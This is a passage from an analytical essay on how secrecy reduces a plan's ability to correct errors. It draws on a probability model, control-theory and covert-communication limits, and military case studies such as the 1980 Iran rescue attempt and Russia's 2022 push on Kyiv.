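| 3% | 48% | 54% | 2.4% |

The modest version of the claim holds in every row, because without opposition the public plan succeeds 89% of the time, more often than any of the secret ones. The strong version depends on q. If opponents would stop a public plan 2% of the time at each step, it succeeds 59% of the time, and a planner with d = 1% does better in secret. The last row shows that a secret planner can always stop checking and still succeed 54% of the time, so a public plan that opponents would stop more than 2.4% of the time at each step is the worse choice at any value of d.

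### Relaxing the assumptions

The numbers are invented, and the model makes several assumptions that real plans break. One is that each step gets a single check, which works independently of all the others. Open planners can add a second reviewer at no risk. If that reviewer independently repairs 80% of the errors the first one missed, the unopposed public plan succeeds 98% of the time. A second check helps the secret planner only if its exposure risk is below about 0.5%. At d = 1%, the secret plan's success rate therefore stays at 73%, and secrecy's penalty grows from 16 points to 25. Secrecy would then be the better choice only if opponents had more than about a 1.5% chance of stopping the public plan at each step.

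A second reviewer with the same blind spots as the first improves neither an open plan nor a secret one, and makes the secret one more likely to be exposed. Secret planners are more likely to end up with such reviewers, because they choose people for discretion, often from among those who already believe in the plan. If checks by insiders fix only half of errors instead of 80%, the secret plan succeeds 60% of the time at d = 1%, and checking stops being worthwhile when d reaches about 1.5%.

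Secret planners can also do better than the basic model suggests, because one check may cover several steps if older mistakes can still be repaired. Suppose the chance of repairing an error is 80% immediately and falls by 10 percentage points with each step of delay. At d = 1%, checking after every second step then raises success from 73% to 78%, because the reduced exposure outweighs the missed repairs. Longer gaps between checks are less successful than this, with checks after every fifth step giving 75%. The most cautious schedule for an open plan is therefore not the best one for a secret plan.

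Checking only when something looks wrong is better still. *Explicit Collusion under Antitrust Enforcement* (Mouraviev, 2013) models companies that secretly fix prices but can't tell whether a low market price comes from weak demand or from a partner who is cheating. Talking would reveal the cause, but it risks legal penalties. Under the best strategy, the companies talk only when the price falls somewhat below a set level. They talk more often when demand is more uncertain or the cartel is larger.

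The same idea helps in the 20-step plan. Suppose the planner can watch for warning signs without any risk, and that these appear after 90% of errors but also after 10% of steps that went well. A planner who checks only after a warning checks at about one step in eight and, at d = 1%, succeeds 82% of the time, which recovers more than half of the secrecy penalty. But this works only for errors that are visible from the outside. For example, a planner who sees an office full of people sitting quietly at their old desks can't tell that the staff list is eight names short.

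The model also assumes that every check carries the same risk of exposure. In practice, an observer who sees the same odd behaviour repeatedly has more evidence to work with. *Demonstration of Entanglement-Enhanced Covert Sensing* (2022) reports an optical example. When the experimenters kept the strength of their probe constant, an adversary trying to detect it made fewer errors as the probing continued. Weakening the probe for longer runs kept the adversary's error rate steady, but the experimenters' own measurements improved more slowly.

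Suppose the first check carries a risk of 0.25%, and the risk rises by 0.25 percentage points with each further check. The tenth check would carry a risk of 2.5%, which is above the threshold, so the planner should stop after nine. The plan then succeeds 60% of the time. Checking at all 20 steps would lower that to 52%, which is worse than never checking. Under these conditions, a long secret plan can use only a limited number of checks, and later steps go uncorrected, so its disadvantage grows faster with length than the basic model implies. An established cover can instead make later checks less risky, since a guard who questions a new inspector on the first visit may let the same person through without questions on the tenth.

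Exposure does not always end a plan either. In the experiment by Andres and colleagues, companies that the authority caught paid a fine and went on playing. If only half of all exposures are fatal, checking is worthwhile up to a risk of about 4.8%, and the secret plan succeeds 80% of the time at d = 1%. An exposed plan may also continue in public. If opponents then stop it 1% of the time at each remaining step, the same rate an open plan faces from the start, the secret plan succeeds 87% of the time, compared with 73% for the open one. Secrecy does almost no harm here, because discovery at worst exposes the planner to the opposition an open planner faces from the start. This calculation assumes that opponents fight a plan they have uncovered no harder than one announced to them, which is doubtful when the hiding itself makes people angry.

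For many secret planners, though, exposure is worse than failure. Officers whose failed coup goes unnoticed keep their posts, while those who are exposed may go to prison. If success scores 1, unnoticed failure 0 and exposure −1, then at d = 1% checking every step is worth 0.55 on average and never checking is worth 0.54. The planner therefore has almost no reason to check, even though checking would raise the chance of success from 54% to 73%. As a result, people with much to lose from discovery may choose to check very few steps, and so make more mistakes than secrecy alone would force on them.

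## Mathematical limits on undetected communication and control

The last section's model used invented exposure risks, but researchers have proved two relevant limits for simple engineered systems. The data-rate theorem of control theory gives the minimum feedback a controller needs, and the square-root law of covert communication gives the maximum information a hidden sender can pass to a receiver. Both theorems are about machines and noisy channels rather than plans, but a secret planner faces a similar problem. Correcting errors that grow requires a steady supply of information, and a watched channel often can't carry one undetected.

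### How much feedback an unstable system needs

The data-rate theorem applies to the drift model when the growth factor a is above 1 and the controller learns about the error only through messages from a sensor. It gives the number of bits, or answers to yes-or-no questions, that these messages must carry per step to keep the error within bounds.

Say the controller knows only that the error lies somewhere in an interval of width L. A message of R bits can take 2ᴿ different values, so at best it narrows the interval to L/2ᴿ. The next step then stretches the interval by a factor of a, and unpredictable disturbances widen it by a further amount w. The controller can push the error up or down, but this moves the whole interval without making it any narrower. The new width is therefore:

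L(next) = (a/2ᴿ) × L + w

If 2ᴿ is greater than a, the width settles at w/(1 − a/2ᴿ). Otherwise it grows without limit. The controller therefore needs R > log₂ a.

Sahai and Mitter, in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, work through an example with a = 1.5 and disturbances between −0.5 and 0.5. The threshold is log₂ 1.5, or about 0.58 bits per step, so one bit per step is enough. The sensor reports only whether the error is positive, and the controller pushes by 1.5 in the opposite direction. Growth and disturbance take an error between 0 and 2 to between −0.5 and 3.5, and the push brings it back to between −2 and 2. Negative errors behave symmetrically, so an error that starts between −2 and 2 stays in that range.

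Some systems have several kinds of error that grow at different rates. For linear systems, *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (Kawan and Yüksel, 2019) gives the required bits per step as the sum of the base-2 logarithms of all the growth factors above 1. Errors that fade by themselves add nothing. A system with growth factors of 1.5, 1.1 and 0.9 needs more than 0.58 + 0.14 + 0 = 0.72 bits per step.

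A growth factor of 1.1 alone requires an average of only about 0.14 bits per step. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) proved in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* that a controller who receives one of a fixed set of messages at every step needs at least two possible messages, or one bit, when the growth factor is 1.1. But if the disturbances are bounded, the sensor can instead send one yes-or-no answer every seventh step. Over seven steps the uncertainty grows by a factor of 1.1⁷, or 1.95, and each answer halves it. With an answer only every eighth step, the uncertainty grows by a factor of 2.14 between answers, so halving it can't keep it from eventually growing without limit.

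This assumes that the controller knows a exactly. Okano and Ishii (2018), in *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties*, derive a higher threshold for a common type of controller that knows a only within some range. If a could be anything from 2.65 to 3.35, their formula requires about 1.88 bits per step. A controller certain that a is 3.35, the worst value in the range, would need only 1.74. Secret planners who could not rehearse a plan know less about how the situation will respond to them, so they need more feedback than open planners and have a harder time getting it.

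### How much a hidden sender can pass on

Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) proved the square-root law in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*. In their model, Alice transmits to Bob while a warden, Willie, listens for any sign of a transmission. Random noise disturbs both Bob's and Willie's receivers. Willie can raise a false alarm when Alice is silent or miss her when she transmits. If he guessed at random, the probabilities of these two errors would add up to 1. Alice wants to keep the sum at 1 − ε or more, where ε is small. If ε = 0.1, and silence and transmission are equally likely beforehand, Willie is right at most 55% of the time.

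Under this condition, Alice can reliably send only on the order of √n bits in n uses of the channel. If she tries to send more, then as n grows, either Willie almost certainly detects her or Bob can't decode the message.

This is because Willie's evidence builds up. Alice's signal adds a small power P to the noise power σ² at Willie's receiver. Relative entropy, a standard measure of how well Willie can tell noise with a signal from noise alone, rises by about P²/(4σ⁴) with each use of the channel, or nP²/(4σ⁴) over n uses. To hold this total constant as n grows, Alice has to reduce her power in proportion to 1/√n. At low power, the number of bits Bob receives per use is roughly proportional to P, so the total over n uses is roughly proportional to n × 1/√n, which is √n.

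Alice needs a hundred times as many uses of the channel to send ten times as many bits, so her rate per use tends to zero, although the total number of bits keeps rising. The proof also assumes that Alice and Bob agreed on a secret codebook beforehand.

Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015), in *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*, extended the law to channels with a limited set of signals. Their result requires that no mixture of Alice's other signals look exactly like her silence to the watcher. Cover breaks a condition of this kind. For example, an employee who already sends dozens of emails a day can choose which ones to send, and in what order, so that the traffic as a whole looks normal.

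The number that multiplies √n depends on the noise. Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, consider a warden who first subtracts every public signal he can predict. The most Alice can send is then approximately:

(σ₀²/σ_B²) × (√δ/ln 2) × √n bits

Here σ₀² is the noise power Willie still faces after the subtraction, σ_B² is the noise power at Bob's receiver, and δ is the relative entropy Alice allows. Setting δ = 0.02 guarantees that Willie is right at most 55% of the time. If Willie and Bob face equal noise, Alice can then send about 0.2√n bits, which is 2 bits in 100 uses and 20 bits in 10,000.

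How much Alice can communicate covertly also depends on how the noise is distributed. Bouette, Luzzi and Wang (2024), in *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels*, studied a watcher who sees exactly what the receiver sees. If the noise is spread evenly over a fixed range, Alice can't communicate covertly at all, because any signal would sometimes push a reading outside that range.

### A heuristic combination of the two limits

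Suppose that a sensor has to report on an unstable system through a watched channel, which it can use once per step. By step n, the controller needs about n × log₂ a bits in total, while the channel can covertly supply c√n bits, where c is the constant from the square-root law. Demand overtakes supply at:

n = (c/log₂ a)²

With a = 1.1 and c = 1, this happens after roughly 53 steps, when supply and demand are both about 7.3 bits. The table shows how much the number of steps depends on a and c.

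| Growth factor (a) | Bits needed per step | Steps until shortage, c = 0.2 | c = 1 | c = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 0.014 | 190 | 4,900 | 19,000 |
| 1.05 | 0.070 | 8 | 200 | 810 |
| 1.1 | 0.14 | 2 | 53 | 210 |

The 53-step figure comes from a heuristic calculation and isn't reliable enough to quote as a result. The constant c alone can change it by a factor of 100. In Ahmadi and colleagues' formula, c is 0.2 if the warden's receiver is as noisy as Bob's and the warden is right at most 55% of the time. For c to be 1, the warden's receiver would need about five times as much noise as Bob's. The square-root law also describes long transmissions. *First- and Second-Order Bounds for Covert Communication Over AWGN Channels* (2023) notes that the law does not fully capture what happens over a limited number of channel uses, so the shortest entries in the table mean little more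 than "almost immediately".

The formula also doesn't account for when the bits arrive. The ordinary capacity of a noisy channel measures how much can get through if the receiver can wait as long as necessary. A controller can't wait, because the error keeps growing in the meantime. Sahai and Mitter show that stabilization therefore requires a stricter measure, anytime capacity, under which the receiver's chance of still being wrong about an old bit has to fall fast enough as time passes. Covert codes of the kind that Bash, Goeckel and Towsley use instead spread the message thinly over all n channel uses, and Bob decodes it at the end. A controller relying on such a code could fail well before the shortage shown in the table.

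Short plans may avoid this problem. With a = 1.1 and c = 1, a 30-step plan ends before the shortage begins, and in a longer plan control worsens gradually. By step 100 the controller is short by 3.75 bits, which leaves its uncertainty about 13 times as wide as at the start if we ignore new disturbances, compared with almost 14,000 times without any messages. By step 200 it is short by more than 13 bits, and its uncertainty is about 10,000 times as wide. The heuristic therefore fits the prediction that secrecy hurts long plans more than short ones, but only for plans in which errors grow.

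### Where the shortage does not arise

If errors fade by themselves, the data-rate theorem requires no feedback to keep them within bounds. The threshold is also zero at a = 1, although errors still accumulate slowly if nobody corrects them.

Alice can also send much more without being detected if Willie doesn't know how much noise to expect. He detects her by noticing slightly more power at his receiver than there should be, and without a reliable baseline he can't tell whether a small rise is a signal or noise. Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Low Probability of Detection Communication*, describe schemes in which a helper sends random interference to confuse the warden, so the number of covert bits can grow in proportion to n rather than √n. In long transmissions the helper has to keep varying the interference power, since Willie could otherwise learn the new level and treat it as normal.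 The workers secretly organizing a strike have a similar advantage if everyone at the company is already complaining about the night shift.

Some channels also have a positive covert rate because of how they carry information. Yan and colleagues cite a result for queues, where the sender hides a message in the timing of ordinary traffic. The covert rate can stay above zero if the sender and receiver share enough secret key material. If that rate is above log₂ a and the bits arrive in time, there is never a shortage of covert bits.

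Hiding when the whole transmission happens helps less. Ahmadi and colleagues note that if Alice secretly picks one of T possible time slots, her limit rises to the order of √(n log T) bits, up to a maximum of order n. Going from a thousand possible slots to a million therefore raises it by only about 41%. A controller would also benefit little from a single burst of messages at an unpredictable time, because it needs information throughout the plan.

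Passive sensing is probably the most important exception for human planners. A planner who can see the state of the plan directly does not have to send anything through a watched channel, so the square-root law does not limit the feedback.

### Corrections that give the controller away

A planner who can sense passively still has to act on what it sees. Amihood and Cohen (2022), in *Covertly Controlling a Linear System*, study a controller, again called Alice, who can measure the state of a drifting system exactly. A watcher sees the same output and tries to decide whether anyone is controlling the system. Amihood and Cohen prove that Alice can't covertly stabilize a system with a growth factor above 1. Without control, such a system would eventually wander far off course, so the watcher only has to wait and see whether it does.

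The drift model provides a rough estimate of how long this takes. With a = 1.1 and a full correction at every step, the variance of the error stays at s², whereas without control it reaches 211s² after 20 steps. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and the watcher looks only at step 20. The watcher concludes that someone is in control if the error is smaller than 2s. If control and no control were equally likely beforehand, the watcher is right about 92% of the time. Looking only at step 40, with a cutoff of 3s, raises this to about 99%.

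This result is the closest thing in the literature to a proof that secrecy and error correction conflict, since it applies even to a controller with perfect information. But it depends on a watcher who knows how the system would behave if left alone and has reason to think that nobody should be steering it. Few situations involving people meet those conditions. A company's managers are supposed to keep it solvent, for example, so nobody is suspicious when they do, and a manager with a hidden aim can pass off corrections to a secret plan as part of the job.

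Alice can do more without the watcher noticing when the system is stable. She can change how quickly errors fade, or reset the system to a typical state. In the journal version, Amihood and Cohen (2024) specify that this holds only under some conditions on the system's parameters and how long it is observed.

Poor information makes hiding harder, though. Amihood and Cohen also consider a controller that receives only the sign of the error, positive or negative. Because it can't match its push to the size of the error, it pushes by a fixed amount at every step, even when no correction is needed. Given enough observations, the watcher can detect these pushes even in a stable system. With a = 0.9 and disturbances spread evenly between −1 and 1, each push is about 0.82, and their formula implies that 75 observations are enough to reduce the sum of the watcher's two error probabilities to 10%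 or less. A secret planner who cuts back on feedback to avoid exposure may therefore make clumsier corrections that are easier to spot.

*Covert Adversarial Actuators in Finite MDPs* (Santi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines when the parts of a control system that carry out the controller's commands can secretly deviate from them.

### Hiding the state of a system

Sometimes everyone knows that a system is under control, and the operator only wants to hide its state. An air force can't hide that a pilot is flying an aircraft, for example, but it may want to keep radar operators from working out where the aircraft is going. In *Adversarial Observability and Performance Trade-offs in Optimal Control* (2025), Fotiadis and Topcu design controllers that hide a system's state from an adversary. The operator sees the full state, while the adversary measures only part of it and tries to infer the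 rest. The controller makes this inference as difficult as possible while keeping a combined measure of deviation from the target and control effort within a set amount of its minimum.

Their simplest example has two variables. The adversary measures the first and tries to infer the second from its influence on the first. The strength of this influence is 0.31 under the minimum-cost controller, 0.19 when the operator accepts a cost up to 0.01 above the minimum, and practically zero at 0.1 above. The minimum cost is about 0.86, so the operator can weaken the influence by more than a third for about 1% in extra cost, and almost eliminate it for about 12%.

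They also simulated an aircraft with five state variables, three of which the adversary could measure. One controller reduced the average visibility of the state by about 20%, with a negligible loss of performance. Another concentrated on the aspect of the state that was already hardest to see. It raised the measure of concealment from under 600 to 31,504 while keeping the performance penalty at most one unit above the minimum, and the adversary's estimate of the fourth variable became unreliable. In a third simulation, the controller had to hide a satellite's height relative to a pursuer that could measure only the distance between them. With a performance penalty at most 50 units above the minimum, the pursuer could still follow the satellite's position along its orbit but made large errors about its height.

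Hiding was easy in these examples partly because the operator could measure everything privately, knew which variables the adversary could measure, and used control signals that the adversary could not see. A planner who depends on accomplices for news of the plan lacks this private view and may have to get the news through the kind of watched channel that the square-root law describes.

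## Military operations planned in secret

Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian general, used the word friction for the small difficulties that make a war go differently from its plan. In *On War* (1832) he compares the commander to a traveller who expects to finish the last two stages of a journey before nightfall. But the next post station has no fresh horses, the country turns hilly, the road gets worse, and the traveller is glad to find any bed. An army meets far more of these difficulties because any one of its thousands of people can cause a delay. Clausewitz thought only experience of war reduced friction much, but he still advised generals to build some of it into peacetime exercises.

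Friction hampers open and secret operations alike. Armies reduce it by rehearsing, scouting, communicating and keeping reserves, and an army that relies on surprise has to give up some of each. The strategist Edward Luttwak makes a similar argument in *Strategy* (1987). His example, which Steven Postrel summarizes in Reason's *The Paradoxes of War*, is a general who can attack along a good road or a bad one. The bad road will break vehicles, tire the soldiers and slow them down, but the defender expects the attack on the good one. A general who attacks at night, in bad weather or before the army is ready also gives up some preparation or fighting strength to gain surprise.

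Postrel adds that game theory can show the outcome of this guessing. Suppose an attack on the good road succeeds 90% of the time if the road is unguarded and 30% if it is guarded. For the bad road, the figures are 60% and 20%. An attacker who always takes the good road will find it guarded and succeed 30% of the time. The best strategy is to choose at random, taking the bad road 60% of the time. The attack then succeeds 48% of the time whatever the defender does. Surprise is therefore worthwhile, even though an attack on an unguarded bad road is 30 percentage points less likely to succeed than one on an unguarded good road.

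Luttwak's general pays mostly at the start, but if secrecy also makes errors compound, the cost should keep growing with every later step.

### The 1980 rescue attempt in Iran

In November 1979, Iranian militants seized the US embassy in Tehran and took more than 60 Americans hostage. The US military spent five and a half months preparing a secret rescue and launched it on 24 April 1980. Radvanyi (2002), in *Operation Eagle Claw*, a paper for the Marine Corps staff college, describes a plan that needed two nights:

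1. Eight helicopters fly nearly 600 nautical miles from the aircraft carrier Nimitz to Desert One, a landing site in the Iranian desert.
2. Six C-130 transport planes bring fuel and 132 soldiers and support staff to the same place from an island off Oman.
3. The helicopters refuel, carry the assault force to a hideout about 50 miles from Tehran, and hide nearby before daylight.
4. On the second night, the soldiers drive to the embassy in vehicles that agents have already obtained. A smaller team goes to the foreign ministry, which holds three of the hostages.
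5. The soldiers free the hostages, and the helicopters pick everyone up in the middle of Tehran.
6. Another force seizes an abandoned air base southwest of the city.
7. The helicopters fly everyone to the base, and jets take them to Egypt.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980), written by six senior officers under Admiral James Holloway, describes how the mission ended before step 3. The commander needed six working helicopters at Desert One. About two hours after takeoff, one crew saw a warning of a possible crack in a rotor blade, landed, and abandoned the aircraft. An hour later the others flew into a cloud of dust and then a thicker one, where a second helicopter lost several flight instruments and turned back. A third reached Desert One with a broken hydraulic pump that nobody could repair there.

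Five working helicopters remained. The commander recommended calling off the mission, and President Carter agreed. As the force prepared to leave, a helicopter struck one of the C-130s while moving to make room for another, and the fire killed eight men.

### Dust, silence and spare helicopters

The dust surprised the pilots, but since December 1979 the planning staff had had access to a survey showing how often suspended dust occurred in different parts of Iran each month. They later included it in an annex to the plan. To preserve secrecy, they kept the forecasters away from the crews and had an intelligence officer carry weather information to the training sites. The pilots therefore couldn't ask the forecasters about anything the forecasts left out, and the forecasters never heard what the pilots needed to know. The reviewers for the Joint Chiefs of Staff think the dust would have been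 more likely to come up in face-to-face meetings, though they concede that it might not have.

For months the planners checked the team's forecasts against satellite photographs and came to trust them. But satellites could not show what lay beneath cloud and were of limited use at night, so the planners mainly tested the forecasts against the weather that was easiest to see. A C-130 flying the route ahead of the helicopters would have met the dust first, and the commander could then have postponed the mission to another night. The planners rejected this flight because one more aircraft over the route might attract attention.

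Once the helicopters were in the air, radio silence kept the crews from sharing what they learned. The leader flew back out of the first cloud, landed, and described the dust to the commander over a special radio that the other crews couldn't hear. The commander told him to continue. The pilot who later turned back did not know, as the crew of the lead C-130 did, that clear air lay about 25 minutes ahead and that the sky over Desert One was clear. He said afterwards that he would probably have gone on if someone had told him.

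Only this loss clearly resulted from secrecy. The hydraulic pump would presumably have failed on an open mission too. The loss after the rotor-blade warning came from a different kind of poor communication. According to Radvanyi, the Marine pilots were flying Navy helicopters with a newer warning system, and nobody had told them that a warning in these aircraft did not require an immediate landing. The reviewers found that this type of helicopter had flown 38,216 hours without a cracked blade. They thought an established squadron might have investigated the warnings, which had already occurred in training, but the planners had assembled a new unit from different services.

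Saving either of these two helicopters would have left six at Desert One, enough to continue the mission. The mission might still have failed, because the helicopters arrived 50 to 85 minutes late and had to reach their hiding place before dawn.

The planners could also have sent more helicopters. The number grew from four to eight as the assault force grew, and the wish to keep the operation small helped to stop it there. The reviewers for the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought that a planner without this constraint would have started with at least ten, and that the Nimitz could have launched eleven. Suppose each helicopter independently has the same chance of reaching Desert One in working order:

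| Chance for each helicopter | At least 6 of 8 arrive | At least 6 of 11 arrive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 80% | 99% |
| 62.5% (the rate on the night) | 37% | 81% |

The table somewhat exaggerates the benefit of adding helicopters, because a dust cloud affects all of them at once. More helicopters would also have made more noise, required training more crews, and led more people aboard the carrier to wonder what the helicopters were for.

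### What the force rehearsed

The rescue force learned a lot from its rehearsals. In the first joint exercise, in December, the helicopter crews navigated so badly at night that the planners replaced nine pilots. The January exercise exposed problems with radios, refuelling, weather and helicopter reliability. By the end of March, after a successful final exercise, the commanders thought they could carry out the rescue.

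They never brought the whole force together, though, partly for fear of being noticed. The closest they came to rehearsing Desert One was an exercise in mid-April with two C-130s and four helicopters. The real site was dark, more crowded, and so loud that people could hardly hear each other. The commander there had no recognizable command post, and some pilots did not know the people giving them orders. Radvanyi adds that the force had never rehearsed withdrawing from Desert One, which it was doing when the aircraft collided. Clearer command would have reduced the confusion, but the reviewers did not think it would have saved the mission, because by then there were too few helicopters.

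Holloway told reporters that "more than 95 percent of what happened went right," according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Hostage-rescue mission's weak link*. He may well have been right, but a plan with twenty essential, independent steps, each with a 95% chance of success, would succeed only 36% of the time.

### Secrecy or a confused command?

The reviewers examined 23 issues and called 11 of them major. Secrecy was one of the 11, and by the reviewers' account of the planners' reasons, it also played a part in seven of the other ten. For example, the planners considered having a small group of experienced outsiders criticize the plan as it developed, but decided against it so that fewer people would know, and so they reviewed their own work. The Joint Chiefs, who had to judge the plan, did not get their usual staff support, and the reviewers found no sign that anyone had written out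 a final version for them to study.

Secrecy does not explain the other three problems. The force had no one at the training site in charge of joint exercises, and it used a landing site beside a road because the planners knew of no better one. It also had no C-130s to guide the helicopters through bad weather, because the planners expected clear skies and thought flying fast and slow aircraft together would complicate the mission. The reviewers believed guide planes would most likely have brought the missing helicopter to Desert One.

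Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, got a franker assessment from William Odom, an army officer on his staff, in *Comments on the Holloway Special Operations Review Group*. Odom agreed that security restrictions had made most of the other major problems worse, although he thought the reviewers were too hard on some of the restrictions. He put more of the blame on how the army, navy, air force and marines worked together. A Marine colonel ran the helicopters and believed he was in charge of them, but nobody had appointed him. A general advised on air operations without a clear role. The officer in command at Desert One was appointed just before the mission. There was no navy commander, although the helicopters flew from a navy ship.

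Secrecy caused some of this confusion. Radvanyi says that the Pentagon had a planning staff ready for such emergencies, but formed a new one because it thought the mission required extreme secrecy. But Odom points to the Rapid Deployment Joint Task Force, a US force created around that time for crises in the Middle East. The force was publicly known, yet it had no navy commander either, and nobody had settled who was responsible for its joint training. So an open operation would probably have suffered from some of the same confusion.

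The two explanations are fairly compatible. Rivalry between the services produced errors, and secrecy prevented a full rehearsal, which would probably have revealed them while there was still time to settle who was in charge.

Much of the secrecy penalty also seems to have been unnecessary. The reviewers thought the planners could have adopted most of the missing measures without endangering the secret if they had worked out more precisely what needed protecting. The planners tended to treat every check as dangerous, but the exposure risk d in the earlier model varied a great deal between checks. A forecaster visiting a training camp in the western United States would have added very little risk, while another plane over Iran would have added more. This is easier to see in hindsight, and the reviewers admit that nobody can say how far the planners could have relaxed security before the secret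 got out. The secret did hold until the last aircraft had left Iran.

The failure does not support the strong version of the claim. The reviewers concluded that in a larger, open attempt, the hostages would probably have died before anyone could reach them. Secrecy made the rescue less reliable, but there was no better open plan.

### Russia's plan to take Kyiv

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was much larger, and its planners kept it secret from most of the people who had to carry it out. In *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine*, published by a British defence institute, Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues (2022) reconstruct the plan from captured orders and data from the Ukrainian general staff. They warn readers to treat their account as testimony rather than scholarship. Two of them took part in Ukraine's wartime decisions, and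 the group can't publish much of the data behind its conclusions.

According to Zabrodskyi and colleagues, Russia planned to defeat Ukraine within ten days and annex it by August. A very small group drew up the plan. Even some deputy heads of branches in the Russian general staff learned of it only days before the invasion, and most combat units received their orders within the last 24 hours.

This secrecy gave Russia a large military advantage. Ukraine expected the main attack in Donbas, in the east, and kept about half of its mobile brigades there. Its foreign partners warned that the real target was Kyiv. But when Ukrainian intelligence listened to the Russian units north of the capital, it found that the soldiers did not expect a war and had not prepared for one. Ukrainian analysts took this as a sign that the threat to Kyiv was a diversion. When the invasion came, the Russians outnumbered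 the defenders north of Kyiv by 12 to 1.

Keeping Russian units ignorant of the invasion plan helped mislead Ukraine, but it also crippled the units. They set off short of food, fuel and ammunition, with maps so old that whole towns were missing. Some soldiers drove into Ukrainian towns with their weapons unloaded. Units took the same roads, got mixed up with each other and blocked the junctions. Because of the secrecy, they had not had time to exchange encryption keys for their radios, so some resorted to phones stolen from local people. Ukrainian forces listened in and used what they heard to aim their artillery.

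Errors compounded because the soldiers did not know the purpose of their orders. The original plan was detailed, but Zabrodskyi and colleagues found that the battalions received only instructions to reach a certain place by a certain time. A battalion commander who found the road blocked could not work out which other route or target would serve the same purpose, and often could not ask because there was no working radio link.

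The plan had no fallback either. The planners assumed that Ukraine's leaders would flee or be captured, that most Ukrainians would be too apathetic to resist, and that Ukraine could raise only 40,000 extra troops. Zabrodskyi and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had asked what would happen if one of these assumptions was wrong. The plan had no points at which commanders were to stop and reconsider, and no independent group seems to have tested it.

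Russia had carried out one large trial. In spring 2021 it massed troops on Ukraine's borders under cover of an exercise, which let the Kremlin leave equipment in place and watch how other governments responded. Those governments dismissed the threat because the supply and support units needed for an invasion were missing. The Kremlin concluded that it could bring those units up faster than the West could send help. The build-up gave Russia useful feedback about foreign governments, but it did not show whether a column could reach Kyiv under fire or how Ukrainians would react to an actual invasion.

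Russia also failed to keep the plan secret from the United States. On 18 February 2022, President Biden said publicly that he believed Vladimir Putin had decided to invade and that Kyiv would be a target. The US government therefore knew more about the plan than most of the soldiers who were about to carry it out. Russia suffered all the harm of keeping its own army uninformed, while the secrecy worked against only some of its opponents, though these included the Ukrainian analysts who helped decide where to place the brigades.

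### How far secrecy explains the retreat from Kyiv

Two comparisons within the Russian forces suggest that a lack of information caused much of the damage. The air force flew from bases in Russia, away from the confusion on Ukrainian roads, and began changing its tactics on the third day. The ground forces near Kyiv took until late March to restore order, and did so mostly after senior officers had gone forward to locate their units. By then the ground forces had lost so much that they soon withdrew.

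The other comparison is with Mariupol, a port in the southeast, where the Russians expected fierce resistance and the commanders on the ground knew they had to take the city. Zabrodskyi and colleagues report that units there also suffered heavy losses at first, but then reorganized into assault groups and gradually captured the city. The Russians had other advantages too, since Mariupol lay deep behind their lines and its defenders had no air defences nearby.

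Russia's army also had weaknesses that had little to do with secrecy. *Russia's Ill-Fated Invasion of Ukraine*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, attributes the failure to poor planning, supply problems and low combat readiness, among other things. The standard battalion groups would have been weak even if their soldiers had been better informed, because commanders put them together from parts of larger units, and about half the members of a group had hardly met before.

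It is also unclear whether Russia would have done better in the open. Zabrodskyi and colleagues think the plan could have succeeded if the army had carried it out competently. Telling the troops weeks earlier would have let them pack food, study maps and load their weapons, but Ukraine would probably have noticed and moved brigades north, reducing Russia's 12-to-1 advantage. Telling battalion commanders a week ahead might have been a better compromise, but the available evidence can't show how much surprise Russia would have lost.

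### Secret operations that kept their feedback

In November 1970, American soldiers flew by helicopter to the Son Tay prison camp near Hanoi to free prisoners of war. They had spent the autumn in Florida rehearsing on a full-size model of the camp, and had practised all or part of the assault about 170 times. They had also rehearsed what to do if any one helicopter failed to arrive. Most of them learned where they were going only hours before takeoff.

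The raiders needed that practice when one helicopter landed its soldiers at the wrong compound, several hundred metres away. The others switched to the alternative plan for a missing group and carried on until the lost soldiers rejoined them. C-130s with all-weather navigation guided the helicopters on this raid, which is why Odom called the absence of such guide planes in Iran ten years later "wholly inexcusable." All the raiders returned, with only minor injuries.

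But the raiders found no prisoners, because North Vietnam had moved them in July, before the rehearsals began. Practice in Florida could not have revealed this. The planners would have had to look into the camp, and low flights over it risked warning the guards. The force had excellent feedback on its own actions but very little on whether the camp was still in use. General Leroy Manor, who commanded the raid, later served on the group that reviewed the Iran mission.

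Egypt's attack across the Suez Canal on 6 October 1973 shows that an army can rehearse a much larger secret operation. Tens of thousands of soldiers had to cross in boats under fire, cut gaps in high sand walls on the far bank, build bridges and bring over tanks before the Israelis could counterattack in strength. Egyptian units had practised their parts for years on other waterways. In trials, engineers found that high-pressure water pumps cut through sand much faster than explosives and bulldozers. They could learn this at home because a sand wall in the Nile delta behaves much like one on the canal.

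The Egyptians used their regular exercises as cover for the final build-up. They had also called up reservists and sent them home many times that year, so another call-up did not look unusual. Israel saw the preparations and mostly took them for an exercise. Most of the Egyptian soldiers apparently did too. According to Israeli accounts of what captured soldiers said, the great majority learned only on the day of the attack that it was real.

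Far fewer soldiers died in the crossing than Egypt's commanders had feared. In the southern sector the water turned the sand to mud and delayed the bridges, but the units had enough time and spare equipment to finish them. Eight days after the crossing, Egypt tried to push further into the Sinai, partly to help its ally Syria, and lost around 250 tanks in a day. The units' thorough rehearsals had not covered this advance. It also took them beyond the protection of their anti-aircraft missiles and against an Israeli army that had by then mobilized, either of which might have been enough to defeat it.

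The rehearsals for the May 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's house in Abbottabad, Pakistan, contained an error. US Navy commandos practised for weeks in the United States on full-size copies of the compound. The copy reportedly had a chain-link fence where the real compound had high solid walls, so air from the helicopter rotors could escape. During the raid, the walls trapped this air and the night was warmer than expected. One of the two assault helicopters lost lift and crash-landed.

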